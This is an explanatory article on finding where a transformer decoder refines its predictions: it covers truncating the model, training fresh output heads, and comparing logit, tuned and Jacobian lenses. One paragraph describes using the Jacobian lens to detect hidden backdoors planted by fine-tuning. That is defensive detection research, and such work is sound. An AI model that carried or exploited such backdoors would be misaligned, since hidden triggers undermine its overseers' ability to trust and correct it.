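# Truncating a transformer decoder and retraining its output head to find where its predictions are refined

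## The method in outline and the background it needs

A transformer decoder, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, predicts the next piece of a text by passing the preceding text through a stack of processing stages called blocks. GPT-3 has 96 blocks. Only the last block's output reaches the part of the model that makes the prediction, so ordinary use doesn't show where in the stack the prediction improved. It might improve a little at every block, or mostly in one short stretch, with the blocks before and after it doing preparatory work, making minor adjustments or contributing little.

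Truncating the decoder is a fairly direct way to look. A researcher cuts the model off partway up, fits a new output layer to the stump and checks how well the result predicts text. For a model with N blocks, and for each depth k from 0 to N, this takes four steps:

1. Keep the first k blocks and drop the rest.
2. Freeze what remains, so that no further training can change its weights.
3. Train a fresh output head, a new linear layer that turns the output of block k into one score for every item in the vocabulary.
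4. Score the predictions on held-out text, which played no part in training the head.

Plotting the score against k gives the depth curve.

Freezing the k blocks ensures that the score measures the existing model. If the blocks kept learning, they would become a smaller language model, and the score would reflect what k blocks can learn to do. A new head is needed because the original was trained only on the output of block N. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (Dau, Khuat and Nguyen, 2026) points out that truncating a model reduces computation but also gives the head inputs unlike those it was trained on. Most of the paper's experiments use recurrent models, which apply the same few blocks repeatedly, but one truncates an ordinary decoder, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In that model, the original head's miscalibration accounted for 16.5% of the apparent loss in quality.

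### Inside a decoder

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of V items (50,257 in GPT-2). An embedding table maps each token to a vector of d numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2), which is the hidden state at depth 0. The model holds one hidden state per token position, and every block changes all of them.

A block consists of an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer. Each takes in a normalized copy of the hidden state and adds its output to the original. At any depth, the hidden state is therefore the token's embedding plus everything the blocks so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Whatever a block adds stays available to all later blocks unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and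 colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

The feed-forward sublayer handles each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, and in a decoder it does so only from earlier positions to later ones. At k = 0, the left end of every depth curve, no attention has been applied, so the head predicts from the current token alone. Elhage and colleagues show that the best such a model can do is approximate bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another ("Obama" after "Barack"). This is the baseline that the blocks have to improve on.

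The output head at the top of the stack normalizes the hidden state and multiplies it by a V-by-d matrix, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) puts one extra head for OPT-2.7B at 130 million parameters. A head at each of 32 layers would therefore add about 4 billion parameters, more than the model's own 2.7 billion. Methods for reading predictions from a hidden state with fewer new parameters include the logit lens, which reuses the original head unchanged, and the tuned lens, which puts a learned d-by-d translator in front of it.

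The usual score is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. Spreading probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary gives a cross-entropy of about 10.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy and can be read as a number of equally likely options, so 3 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 20. A perplexity plot makes the early blocks look more important than a cross-entropy plot of the same run does, because a fall from 6 nats to 5 takes perplexity from 403 to 148, while a fall from 3 to 2 takes it only from 20 to 7. Some studies instead measure how close the truncated model's probabilities are to the full model's, usually with KL divergence. This score also rewards a truncated model for reproducing the full model's mistakes.

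### Why refinement seems plausible

Write h_k for the hidden state after k blocks and F_k for everything that the next block adds, attention and feed-forward output together. Then

h_(k+1) = h_k + F_k(h_k).

(F_k also depends, through attention, on the hidden states of earlier positions, which the notation omits.) Each block adds a correction to the hidden state it receives. One could therefore treat every h_k as a draft of the final hidden state, and the predictions at successive depths as successive drafts of the final prediction.

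Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, made this case for image networks with the same additive form. They proposed that groups of neighboring layers all estimate the same features, each improving on the last estimate. This would explain why removing almost any single layer from a residual network raises its error only slightly. If each layer instead built a new, more abstract representation out of the one below, as was commonly thought, removing a layer should disrupt everything above it. That does happen in a 15-layer network without additive connections, where removing a layer raises error on a ten-class task to around 90%, the same as guessing.

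Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the idea a mathematical form. If the update is small, the loss L after a block is approximately

L(h_k + F_k(h_k)) ≈ L(h_k) + F_k(h_k) · ∂L/∂h_k.

Training lowers the left side, which pushes F_k to point against the gradient. Each block then takes something like one step of gradient descent on the hidden state. The updates did point that way in the image networks tested. But the argument also requires the updates to be small, and in two of the four architectures the first few blocks changed the hidden state by up to twice its own length. Dropping those blocks ruined accuracy. The approximation doesn't apply to updates that large, so even on this account the early blocks may be doing something other than refining.

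There is one more reason to expect gradual change in transformers. In the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, penalizes many small updates less than one big one. Nostalgebraist also acknowledged that a model could rotate its hidden state at every block and still perform exactly the same computation, in which case the intermediate states would not look like drafts of the final prediction.

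Some recent models do not follow the simple equation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models that use a different kind of connection between blocks, introduced by Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) in *mHC*. The residual stream becomes several parallel streams (typically four), and learned matrices mix them as they pass through the blocks. Anyone truncating such a model first has to decide how the output head should read several streams.

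### Alain and Bengio's probes, and early exit

The truncation method descends from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier, or "probe", on the features of each layer to predict the same labels as the network. They blocked the probes' gradients so that training the probes did not change the network. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. In a transformer decoder, the equivalent of a probe is a new output head trained to predict the next token from a layer's features.

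Fitting the probe is a convex problem. With the network frozen, the features are fixed, so each class's score is a linear function of the probe's weights. The cross-entropy for one example is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the scores, which is convex, minus the score of the correct class, which is linear. Averaging over examples preserves convexity. There are therefore no bad local minima, and a probe that trains for long enough reaches the lowest training loss that any linear probe could reach on those features. Training can take many steps, though. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that new V-by-d heads on language models took considerably more steps to train than translators did, and often ended at a worse perplexity.

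On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 0.99 at the raw pixels to 0.31 at the last residual block. The error rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77, at a point where the network shrinks the image. Alain and Bengio concluded that linear separability, or how easily a linear classifier can tell the classes apart, rises almost monotonically with depth. This surprised them because the training objective applies directly only to the last layer.

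By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, a layer computed from the one below cannot carry more information about the image or its label than the lower layer does. Deeper layers improve the form of that information, increasing what later theory calls usable information. The paper illustrates this with a photograph of a lion and a dump of its raw bytes. Both contain the lion, but only the photograph lets a person recognize it in time to run. In a decoder, attention can bring a position information that it did not have before, so the inequality holds for all the positions taken together rather than for each one separately.

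Two smaller experiments in the same paper show a use and a limit of depth curves. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half. It trained successfully, and only the probes revealed that the first half contributed nothing. But in a small digit-recognition network, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across randomly set layers before any training, so a curve that improves with depth doesn't prove that the layers learned anything.

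Language researchers took up probing at around the same time, mostly with labels such as parts of speech. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews that work and identifies its main limitation. The probe and the model are trained separately, so a good probe score doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe found. Truncation studies are somewhat better placed because the fresh head is trained on the model's own task, next-token prediction, so the label is clearly relevant. However, they still don't show whether the later blocks rely on the same features as the head.

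Early-exit models also make predictions from intermediate layers, but they do so for speed. *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) adds side classifiers partway up an image network, and an input leaves at the first one whose prediction is confident enough. In a small digit classifier, 94% of the images left at the first exit, and the network ran 5.4 times as fast on an ordinary processor. The side classifiers resemble fresh heads, but they train jointly with the rest of the network, which adapts the early layers to the early exits, so a depth curve from such a model describes a network trained to exit early.

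Engineers have since added exits to language models, including Llama 2, though the approach now looks less promising than it did. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested exits under ideal conditions, letting a model stop only where its intermediate output already resembled the final one. With a small permitted loss of accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 2 7B could skip 4.69% of its layers, Llama 3 8B only 0.18%, and OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model 7.26%. These figures were measured with each model's original head, so they set no upper limit on how well a newly trained head could predict at the same depths.

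### Three questions for one curve

People use depth curves to study what can be read out of the hidden state at depth k, what block k adds, and what the full model depends on. Strictly, a depth curve shows only what a linear head can read out. The change in the curve from depth k − 1 to k is one measure of what block k adds. The size of the block's update to the hidden state is another, and the two need not match. To find out what the full model depends on, researchers have to intervene by removing or altering a block, running everything above it, and measuring how the output changes.

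Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured all three on Llama 3.1 70B, mostly with ten grade-school math problems. Around the middle blocks, the updates became much smaller relative to the hidden state, and the predictions read out with the original head began to approach the final ones. Skipping a block in the second half barely changed what later blocks computed, but it changed the model's output about as much as skipping an earlier block. So a block can make a small update and barely affect later blocks, yet still matter a good deal to the output.

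A probe can read information at a layer where changing that information has little effect on the model's final layer. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect how expert its conversation partner was. The probes did best at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy where chance is 25%. But when the researchers injected the difference between two levels of expertise at that layer, almost none of it reached the last layer (a normalized effect of 0.01, where 1 means full transmission). At layer 36 the effect was 0.86. The difference is large, but the study covers only one model and 28 synthetic dialogues, so the layer numbers may not carry over to other settings.

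Published accounts often go further than reading out. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), for example, describes models as following a "Guess-then-Refine" pattern, in which early layers promote frequent tokens as statistical guesses and later ones replace them with words that fit the context. That may be right. However, a trained head would produce the same early pattern from any hidden state that told it little, because frequent words are the safest prediction without context, and the guess would then belong to the head. To treat a depth curve as a map of where the decoder does its computing, one has to assume all of the following:

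- Training of the fresh head has converged, and equally well at every depth.
- The head only reads. With V times d weights of its own it might do part of the predicting, and even random blocks can give it useful features.
- A linear head picks up whatever matters, so that a flat stretch of curve means idle blocks. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) cautions against this about its own results: its readout recovers a model's next sub-goal from about layer 40 onward, which does not show that the sub-goal first appears there.
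- An improvement between two depths is the work of the block between them, even if that block merely unpacked what an earlier one had prepared.
- The discarded blocks, in the full model, rely on the same information as the fresh head.
- Work counts where it happens. A block can also leave something in one token's hidden state for attention to fetch when the model predicts a later token, and the score at the first position gives no credit for that.

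## Choosing what reads the truncated model

The method above trains a new output head at every depth, but researchers also read truncated models with both simpler tools and more powerful ones. The choice of tool can change where a computation seems to happen. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model gets from "best" to "worst" when it completes a pattern. With the original head, the components involved are legible only at layers 9 to 11, and everything earlier looks like noise. Adding a learned map in front of the same head makes them legible six layers earlier.

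### Four readouts, in order of freedom

W is the original head's V-by-d matrix, and norm is the normalization applied before it. Each readout below turns the hidden state h_k into V scores. The parameter counts are for a single depth of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 blocks.

| Readout | Scores at depth k | New parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original head applied early (logit lens) | W norm(h_k) | none |
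| Original head after a translator (tuned lens) | W norm(A_k h_k + b_k) | about 17 million |
| Fresh head | U_k norm(h_k) | about 525 million |
| Fresh head with its own decoder block G_k | U_k norm(h_k + G_k(h_k)) | about 0.7 billion |

Here A_k is a d-by-d matrix, b_k is a vector of d numbers and U_k is a new V-by-d matrix. Llama-3.1-8B has V = 128,256 and d = 4,096, so a fresh head U_k has 128,256 × 4,096 = 525,336,576 weights, and the translator's matrix A_k has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216. Fresh heads after all 32 blocks would have 16.8 billion parameters in total, about twice as many as the model itself. Thirty-two translators would have 537 million, slightly more than one fresh head.

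*AdaDecode* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure in the last row for EESD, an early-exit system that adds a decoder layer and a full head. The added layer contains attention, so at k = 0 the truncated model is a one-block transformer and the curve no longer starts from the bigram baseline. A readout like this also does a good deal of computation itself, which makes it harder to tell how much of the score comes from the frozen blocks.

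A readout can also be nonlinear without any new weights. In 2021 nostalgebraist, who had introduced the logit lens a year earlier, tried keeping the model's own last block in the readout, which gives W norm(h_k + F_(N−1)(h_k)). This was meant to get sensible predictions from GPT-Neo, on which the plain logit lens had failed, but it only partly worked.

### Why the original head misleads at early depths

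Starting from the hidden state at depth k, the full model's scores are

W norm(h_k + F_k(h_k) + F_(k+1)(h_(k+1)) + … + F_(N−1)(h_(N−1))).

The logit lens deletes everything after h_k inside the brackets. On GPT-2 this crude step often gives sensible results. In *interpreting GPT*, the head's prediction for the continuation of "an aut" was "oreceptor" partway up the model and the correct "oregressive" later on. Other early predictions were nonsense, such as "Garland".

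The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that it performed poorly on BLOOM and on the 125-million-parameter version of OPT. In more than half of those models' layers, its top prediction was often the current token rather than a plausible next one.

Part of the trouble is that truncation deletes the sum of the later updates. If those updates do not average to zero, the original head learned its weights on hidden states that include a typical offset, which h_k lacks. The hidden state may also use different coordinates at different depths. Belrose and colleagues compared covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together, across depths. The matrices were less alike when more blocks separated them, and they often changed sharply at the final layer. A direction that W uses for one feature may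 therefore represent something else, or nothing, halfway up the decoder.

Outlier dimensions, a few coordinates of the hidden state with very high variance, add to the problem because they are spread unevenly over the depths. In Pythia 12B, one early layer introduces two of them, which then dominate the covariance. Normalization divides the vector by its overall size, so outliers shrink all the other coordinates. If 4,095 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 300, the root-mean-square size is about 4.8 instead of 1, and normalization shrinks every ordinary coordinate to about a fifth of what the head would otherwise receive. If the outliers are present at one depth and absent at another, the original head's scores change even when the useful part of the hidden state does not.

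To measure the resulting bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each vocabulary item over all positions in a text, once for the readout and once for the full model, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. An unbiased readout would score zero. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens scored about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the last block kept in the readout. By the same measure, the smallest Pythia model tested, with 160 million parameters, differs from the 12-billion-parameter one by 0.0068 bits. A bias of 4 bits means that the readout gives tokens a sixteenth of the probability the full model gives them, as a geometric mean weighted by how often the full model predicts each token. The bias is also a lower limit on the average disagreement at individual positions, since averaging can cancel differences between two sets of predictions but cannot create them.

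This bias is large enough to rule out interpreting the logit lens as showing a belief that each block updates on new evidence. Belrose and colleagues point out that a rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction. Here the direction is predictable, so anyone who knew which words the readout underrates could bet on those words and expect to win.

The choice of lens can change a finding drastically. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used the tuned lens to find that early guesses tend to be frequent words. With the logit lens, most of the top early predictions in the same study came from outside the thousand most common tokens. The paper attributes this to the logit lens failing at early depths, which is probably right. But both lenses were applied to the same hidden states, so neither set of predictions can simply be taken as the model's own prediction at those depths.

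Late depths are safer to interpret, but a sudden improvement there can still be ambiguous. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". When the phrase recurred, "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers, although the earlier copy was available throughout. The model may retrieve the word late, or it may represent the word earlier in a form that W does not decode. The logit lens cannot distinguish between these explanations.

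### Learning a translator

The smallest repair is to replace the deleted sum with a learned constant, giving W norm(h_k + b_k). This restores the average offset but not the coordinates. The tuned lens therefore multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix as well:

TunedLens_k(h_k) = W norm(A_k h_k + b_k).

Belrose and colleagues start A_k as the identity matrix and b_k as zero, so training begins from the logit lens. They then minimize the KL divergence from the full model's probabilities to the readout's. Because the target is the full model's predictions instead of the true next tokens, training does not reward the translator for learning anything about the text that the full model has not learned. Training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. Training a full set of translators takes under an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors.

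On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth, and its curves differed less between independently trained models. Its perplexity also tended to fall smoothly from each layer to the next. The advantage also held for GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and BLOOM. On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens did substantially better whether or not the readouts included the model's last block. Its bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B was also much smaller. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* found a similar gap in the middle layers, where accuracy was 0.05 to 0.08 with the original head alone and 0.30 to 0.36 with a learned linear map in front of it.

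A translator trained at one depth usually works at neighboring depths with a modest loss, which is smaller where the covariance matrices are more alike (a rank correlation of −0.78 in Pythia 12B). Belrose and colleagues also applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. Compared with translators trained on Vicuna itself, the LLaMA translators raised the divergence from the model's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general text, with no significant difference on chat data. This makes it practical to compare a model before and after fine-tuning with the same translators.

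The original head with a translator (the tuned lens) does not always beat the original head alone (the logit lens). *LatentLens* (2026) compared them on the image tokens that vision-language models feed to their decoders. The tuned lens gained 1.8 percentage points over the logit lens on one pair of models and did worse on the other three. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can be used to explain closed ones, swapping one lens for the other did not notably change the results, though that check used a single training run. Neither study measured next-token perplexity on ordinary text, where the evidence for the tuned lens is strongest.

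### Linear shortcuts between depths

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, arrived at a similar readout by ordinary linear regression. They ran sentences through the model, recorded the hidden states at depth k and at the top, and chose the matrix A that minimizes the sum of

‖A h_k − h_N‖²

over the recorded pairs. The original head then reads A h_k. Regression needs no gradient descent, but it aims at the final hidden state instead of the final probabilities. It works just as hard on differences that the head ignores as on those that change the prediction.

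On the 48-block GPT-2, the researchers fitted each map on one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested it on another 3,000. At early depths, the readout's top token matched the full model's 28% to 45% of the time and was among the full model's top ten 62% to 82% of the time. Up to layer 44, the rate of exact matches was more than 20 percentage points higher than with the original head alone.

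The same technique works between any two depths, not only between depth k and the top. On a 24-block GPT-2, Yom Din and colleagues tried schedules that alternate between running some blocks and skipping others with a linear map. Some of these schedules agreed with the full model more often than running the same number of blocks from the bottom and then skipping to the end. A depth curve therefore measures only the first k blocks, which are not always the best k blocks to keep.

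### AdaDecode's trained heads

AdaDecode speeds up text generation by starting on the next token as soon as an intermediate layer's prediction is confident enough, then later checking that prediction against the full model. Wei and colleagues placed heads after layers 8, 16 and 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each head is the original matrix W multiplied by a learned d-by-d matrix, so it is a translator without the constant b_k. They trained these heads to match the full model's probabilities and kept the model itself frozen.

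At these three depths, the original head gave low probabilities to most of the tokens that the model went on to generate, while the trained heads gave high probabilities to many of them. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the system with trained heads ran 1.51 times as fast as ordinary generation. With the original head it ran at 0.84 times the ordinary speed, so the early guesses took more time than they saved.

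This is good evidence that the middle of the model holds more of the final prediction than the original head can show, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary text. Wei and colleagues trained the heads separately for each task on answers the model had written, using 974 problems for programming. With heads trained on a mixture of tasks, the speedup fell to 1.29. The system also acts only on confident predictions, whereas a depth curve averages over every token, including the hard ones.

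Wei and colleagues also tried full-size fresh heads at the same three depths. These have about 1.6 billion parameters in total, against 50 million for the small ones, and the speedup was 1.49, practically the same as with the small heads. They explain this by saying that the small heads lose nothing, and they offer a proof in the appendix.

### Can a translator do everything a fresh head can?

The lemma in the appendix, that any fresh head U can be written as U = WT for some d-by-d matrix T, is false for every language model whose vocabulary is larger than its hidden size, which includes practically all of them. If it were true, a translator could match any fresh head with 31 times fewer parameters, and nobody would need to train a fresh head.

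The proof begins by showing that W has full rank, and a check of its singular values in three models supports this. The proof then sets

T = (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ U,

so that WT is the projection of U onto the column space of W, the set of all score vectors that W can produce. So far this is correct. The next step asserts that U already lies in that space because W has full rank, and this does not follow. W has d columns, so full rank means that its column space has d dimensions, while the columns of U are vectors with V entries. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is 4,096 dimensions out of 128,256.

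A tiny case shows the failure. Take a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state that is a single number h, so V = 3 and d = 1. Let the original head be W = (1, 0, 0) and the fresh head U = (0, 1, 0), both written as columns. A translator is then a single number t, and the two sets of scores are

- translated original head: (th, 0, 0)
- fresh head: (0, h, 0)

No value of t makes these equal unless h = 0.

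The lemma still fails if we compare probabilities instead of scores. Softmax gives the same probabilities when the same constant is added to every score, so the two heads agree only if the differences between their scores, (th, −h, 0), are all equal. The last difference is 0, so h would again have to be 0. At h = 1, for example, the fresh head gives the second token a probability of 0.58. The translated head can't give it more than 0.5, because it always gives the second and third tokens equal probabilities. Adding a constant b_k does not help, since it only changes the first score.

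For larger models, we can count dimensions. Translators have d² free parameters, while fresh heads have V × d. Allowing constant shifts adds at most d dimensions to the translators' count. The lemma about matrices therefore fails whenever V > d, and the weaker version about probabilities fails whenever V > d + 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, translated heads have about 3% as many dimensions as fresh heads.

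It is less clear how much this restriction matters in practice. For example, a translator cannot separate two tokens with identical rows in W, but neither can the full model. The restriction probably matters most at early depths, where the hidden state is often consistent with several contexts. The best match to the full model is then an average of its predictions over those contexts. W can produce the scores behind each prediction, but usually not the logarithm of the average prediction. A fresh head can learn a different set of possible scores and may match this average more closely, but it is harder to train. The equal speedups in AdaDecode do not settle the question, because they come from confident predictions on a narrow task.

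Conversely, a fresh head can do everything a translator can only if both apply the normalization at the same point. If both normalize first, the translated scores are W A_k norm(h_k), and a fresh head with U_k = W A_k reproduces them exactly, so a fully trained fresh head cannot have a higher training loss than the translator. The tuned lens, however, normalizes after the translation. If the normalization divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, as in Llama, and b_k is left out, the tuned lens divides its scores by the size of A_k h_k, whereas a fresh head that normalizes first divides by the size of h_k. The ratio of these sizes varies by position, so a fresh head with U_k = W A_k (with the normalization's fixed weights absorbed) would rank the tokens in the same order but could not match the tuned lens's confidence at every position.

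So a fresh head that scores worse than a tuned lens may be undertrained or may lack this freedom. Normalizing first in both rules out the second explanation. It also makes training the translator a convex problem, as training the fresh head already is.

### The Jacobian lens

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic introduced a readout that has a matrix like the tuned lens's but does not train it to match predictions. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, described by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gets its matrix from derivatives. Suppose someone nudges the hidden state at depth k and position t. The nudge passes through the remaining blocks and shifts the final hidden state at position t and at later positions t′. For small nudges the shift is linear, and the Jacobian is the d-by-d matrix that describes it. The J-lens averages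 this matrix over prompts and positions:

J_k = E[∂h_(N,t′) / ∂h_(k,t)], with t′ ≥ t,

and computes the scores as W norm(J_k h_k). Setting J_k to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand prompts. Each prompt takes one forward pass and d backward passes, but this only has to be done once per model. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note that the reference code differs from the published formula by summing the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and by skipping the first 16 positions of each prompt. Anyone replicating the results has to decide which version to follow.

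Unlike the other readouts, the J-lens is meant to find concepts that the model is disposed to put into words, now or later, including ones that never appear in the output. Gurnee and colleagues object that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the final answer on prompts that need an unstated intermediate step. This is a fault when the goal is to find such concepts, but a depth curve measures how well the hidden state predicts the next token, so its readout should skip ahead.

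There is a close mathematical link to the regression of Yom Din and colleagues. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the remaining blocks as a function f of one hidden state h. If h follows a Gaussian distribution, then the average derivative of f equals

Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹,

which is the slope that least-squares regression would find. Real hidden states are not Gaussian and real blocks are not linear, so the two matrices differ. On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that both sources of error grew toward the early layers. This fits with Gurnee and colleagues' own report that J-lens readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model.

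Replications have had mixed results, partly depending on model size. *JLence*, a personal code repository, compares how often each lens's top token matches the model's. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens did as well as the J-lens or better in the middle layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens did better through the middle layers, with a match rate of 0.107 against 0.027 at layer 19. On Gemma-2-9b, the J-lens scored 0.11 to 0.14 between layers 19 and 26, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for the logit lens, but the logit lens did better closer to the output. Even where the J-lens did better, its top token differed from the model's almost nine times out of ten.

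The J-lens does much better than the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts. Given a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25 of Gemma-2-9b, while the logit lens showed noise until layer 31. The repository did not reproduce another main finding, that intervening on these concepts can disrupt reasoning while leaving more automatic abilities intact. According to the repository, this effect may appear only in larger models.

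Petrowitsch and colleagues used the J-lens to look for hidden backdoors by decoding differences between a fine-tuned model and its base into words. When they decoded differences in weights, the J-lens gave the backdoor's target word a better median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the rank after they combined all the layers, because the same unrelated words also rose in many of them. When they decoded differences in hidden states, it helped with only some backdoors.

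Some of the noise at early layers comes from the J-lens itself. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a post on the Alignment Forum, changes how derivatives pass backward through the normalization and feed-forward sublayers so that fewer errors build up. Given a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the modified lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did not show it until layer 14. The modified lens improved on the J-lens in all but the smallest models tested. An uninformative J-lens readout at an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the model has not yet computed anything relevant.

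A good J-lens readout is also selective. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that it favors "coherent features", which Petrowitsch and colleagues explain as directions in which a small change grows from layer to layer and has a consistent effect across positions and contexts. The readout may miss information that the model uses in only one kind of context.

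### Which readout suits which question

A fresh head is the direct way to measure how well a linear head can predict the next token from the hidden state at depth k, because it is the only linear readout in the table that W does not constrain. Training one takes a lot of compute, so on a large model one might train translators at every depth and fresh heads at a few, to see whether the constraint from W makes a difference.

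The logit lens measures how closely the hidden state matches the form the original head was trained to read. An engineer needs to know this before letting a model exit early without added weights. The lens is a poor measure of what the first k blocks have computed, although refitting a single temperature, which rescales all the scores, can correct the part of the error that comes from misplaced confidence. It is more useful alongside a newly trained head. Where the lens's curve improves while the new head's curve stays flat, the blocks are probably converting a prediction into its final format rather than improving it.

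A tuned lens is better for following the full model's prediction from layer to layer, especially across many models or fine-tuned versions of one model. In causal tests, the directions that most affected the tuned lens also tended to affect the model's output. The J-lens or one of its refinements is better for finding a concept that the model works out on the way to an answer but never writes down, as long as the model is fairly large and the layer is not too early. The J-lens is unsuitable for drawing a depth curve because its agreement with the model's next-token predictions is low.

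A readout with its own decoder block is useful for building a good small model from the first k blocks of a large one. The added block may do work that the discarded blocks used to do, which helps the small model but makes it harder to find where the original decoder does that work.

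## Training a new output head at each depth

Training a new head is ordinary logistic regression with one class per vocabulary item, but the size of the problem makes it hard. Published recipes use anywhere from about 8,000 to more than a billion tokens of training text. With too little text or too few steps, the depth curve reflects how well the heads are trained as much as it reflects the model itself.

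### The procedure

One pass through the frozen blocks produces the hidden states at every depth, so all the heads can learn from the same batch of text:

```
freeze(model)                            # and switch dropout off
for k in depths:
    head[k] = copy(norm, W)              # a separate copy for each depth
    opt[k]  = Adam(head[k], lr[k])

for batch in training_text:
    without gradients:
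        h = hidden_states(model, batch)  # h[0] ... h[N] in one pass
        target = next_tokens(batch)      # or the full model's probabilities
    for k in depths:
        loss = cross_entropy(head[k](h[k]), target)
        update head[k] with opt[k]
    at intervals, for k in depths:
        score head[k] on tuning_text and keep the best version

for k in depths:
    curve[k] = score of the best head[k] on test_text
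```

On a large model, there may only be enough compute to train heads at eight or ten depths. These should include k = 0 and k = N, and preferably k = 1 and k = N − 1, because evenly spaced depths can miss sharp changes near the ends.

The heads share no weights, so training them side by side gives the same result as training them one at a time. If they don't all fit into memory, one can train them in groups, as long as every group gets the same text in the same order. One new head for Llama-3.1-8B takes about 8.4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, counting the weights, their gradients and the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps for each weight.

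Copying the weights matters because the output head and the embedding table are a single matrix in GPT-2 and some other models. Training a head that still shared this matrix would change the hidden states the head takes as input. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *EE-Tuning* that this sharing would also require a backward pass through the whole network. At k = N, some software returns the hidden state after the final normalization, although it returns all the earlier ones before it. A new head with its own normalization would then normalize the last hidden state twice.

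The blocks can be run once and the hidden states saved for many passes of training. At 16-bit precision, though, those at one depth of Llama-3.1-8B take 8 kilobytes per token, or about 540 gigabytes for the 66 million tokens used to train a tuned lens. Saved hidden states therefore tend to come from a small text, and training on it for many passes makes overfitting more likely.

The text should be divided into separate parts for training, for choosing learning rates and stopping points, and for computing the final scores. Each document should be in only one part, since the second half of an article repeats names and topics from the first. Ideally, the frozen model was not trained on any of the text, because hidden states for memorized passages may predict the next token unusually well. When the model's original validation set was available, Belrose and colleagues trained their translators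 on one portion of it and tested them on another.

Ready-made software exists for small models. Transformer Heads' *Readme File* describes a library for attaching heads to chosen layers of a pretrained model, with an example notebook that trains many next-token heads on GPT-2 at once.

### EE-Tuning

Pan and colleagues tested this kind of training on models with up to 70 billion parameters, aiming to convert trained language models into early-exit models with little compute. They froze the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2-Chat and attached eight exits to each at equal intervals, from one eighth of the depth to the top. The 40-block 13B model therefore had an exit after every fifth block. The top exit sat beside the original head and was used only for comparison.

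The experiments on the 13B model compared four exit designs. The simplest was a bare V-by-d matrix. The second, called a fresh head in this report, added a normalization before the matrix. The third added a feed-forward sublayer before the fresh head, and the fourth added a complete transformer block there instead. Training used the ordinary next-token loss and ran for 40,000 steps of 16 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, or about 1.3 billion tokens in total. The learning rate rose briefly to 0.0001 and then fell linearly to 0.00001. Because the blocks above the exit did not have to run, training a single feed-forward exit a quarter of the way up took at most 20 GPU-hours on the 13B model and 120 on the 70B model.

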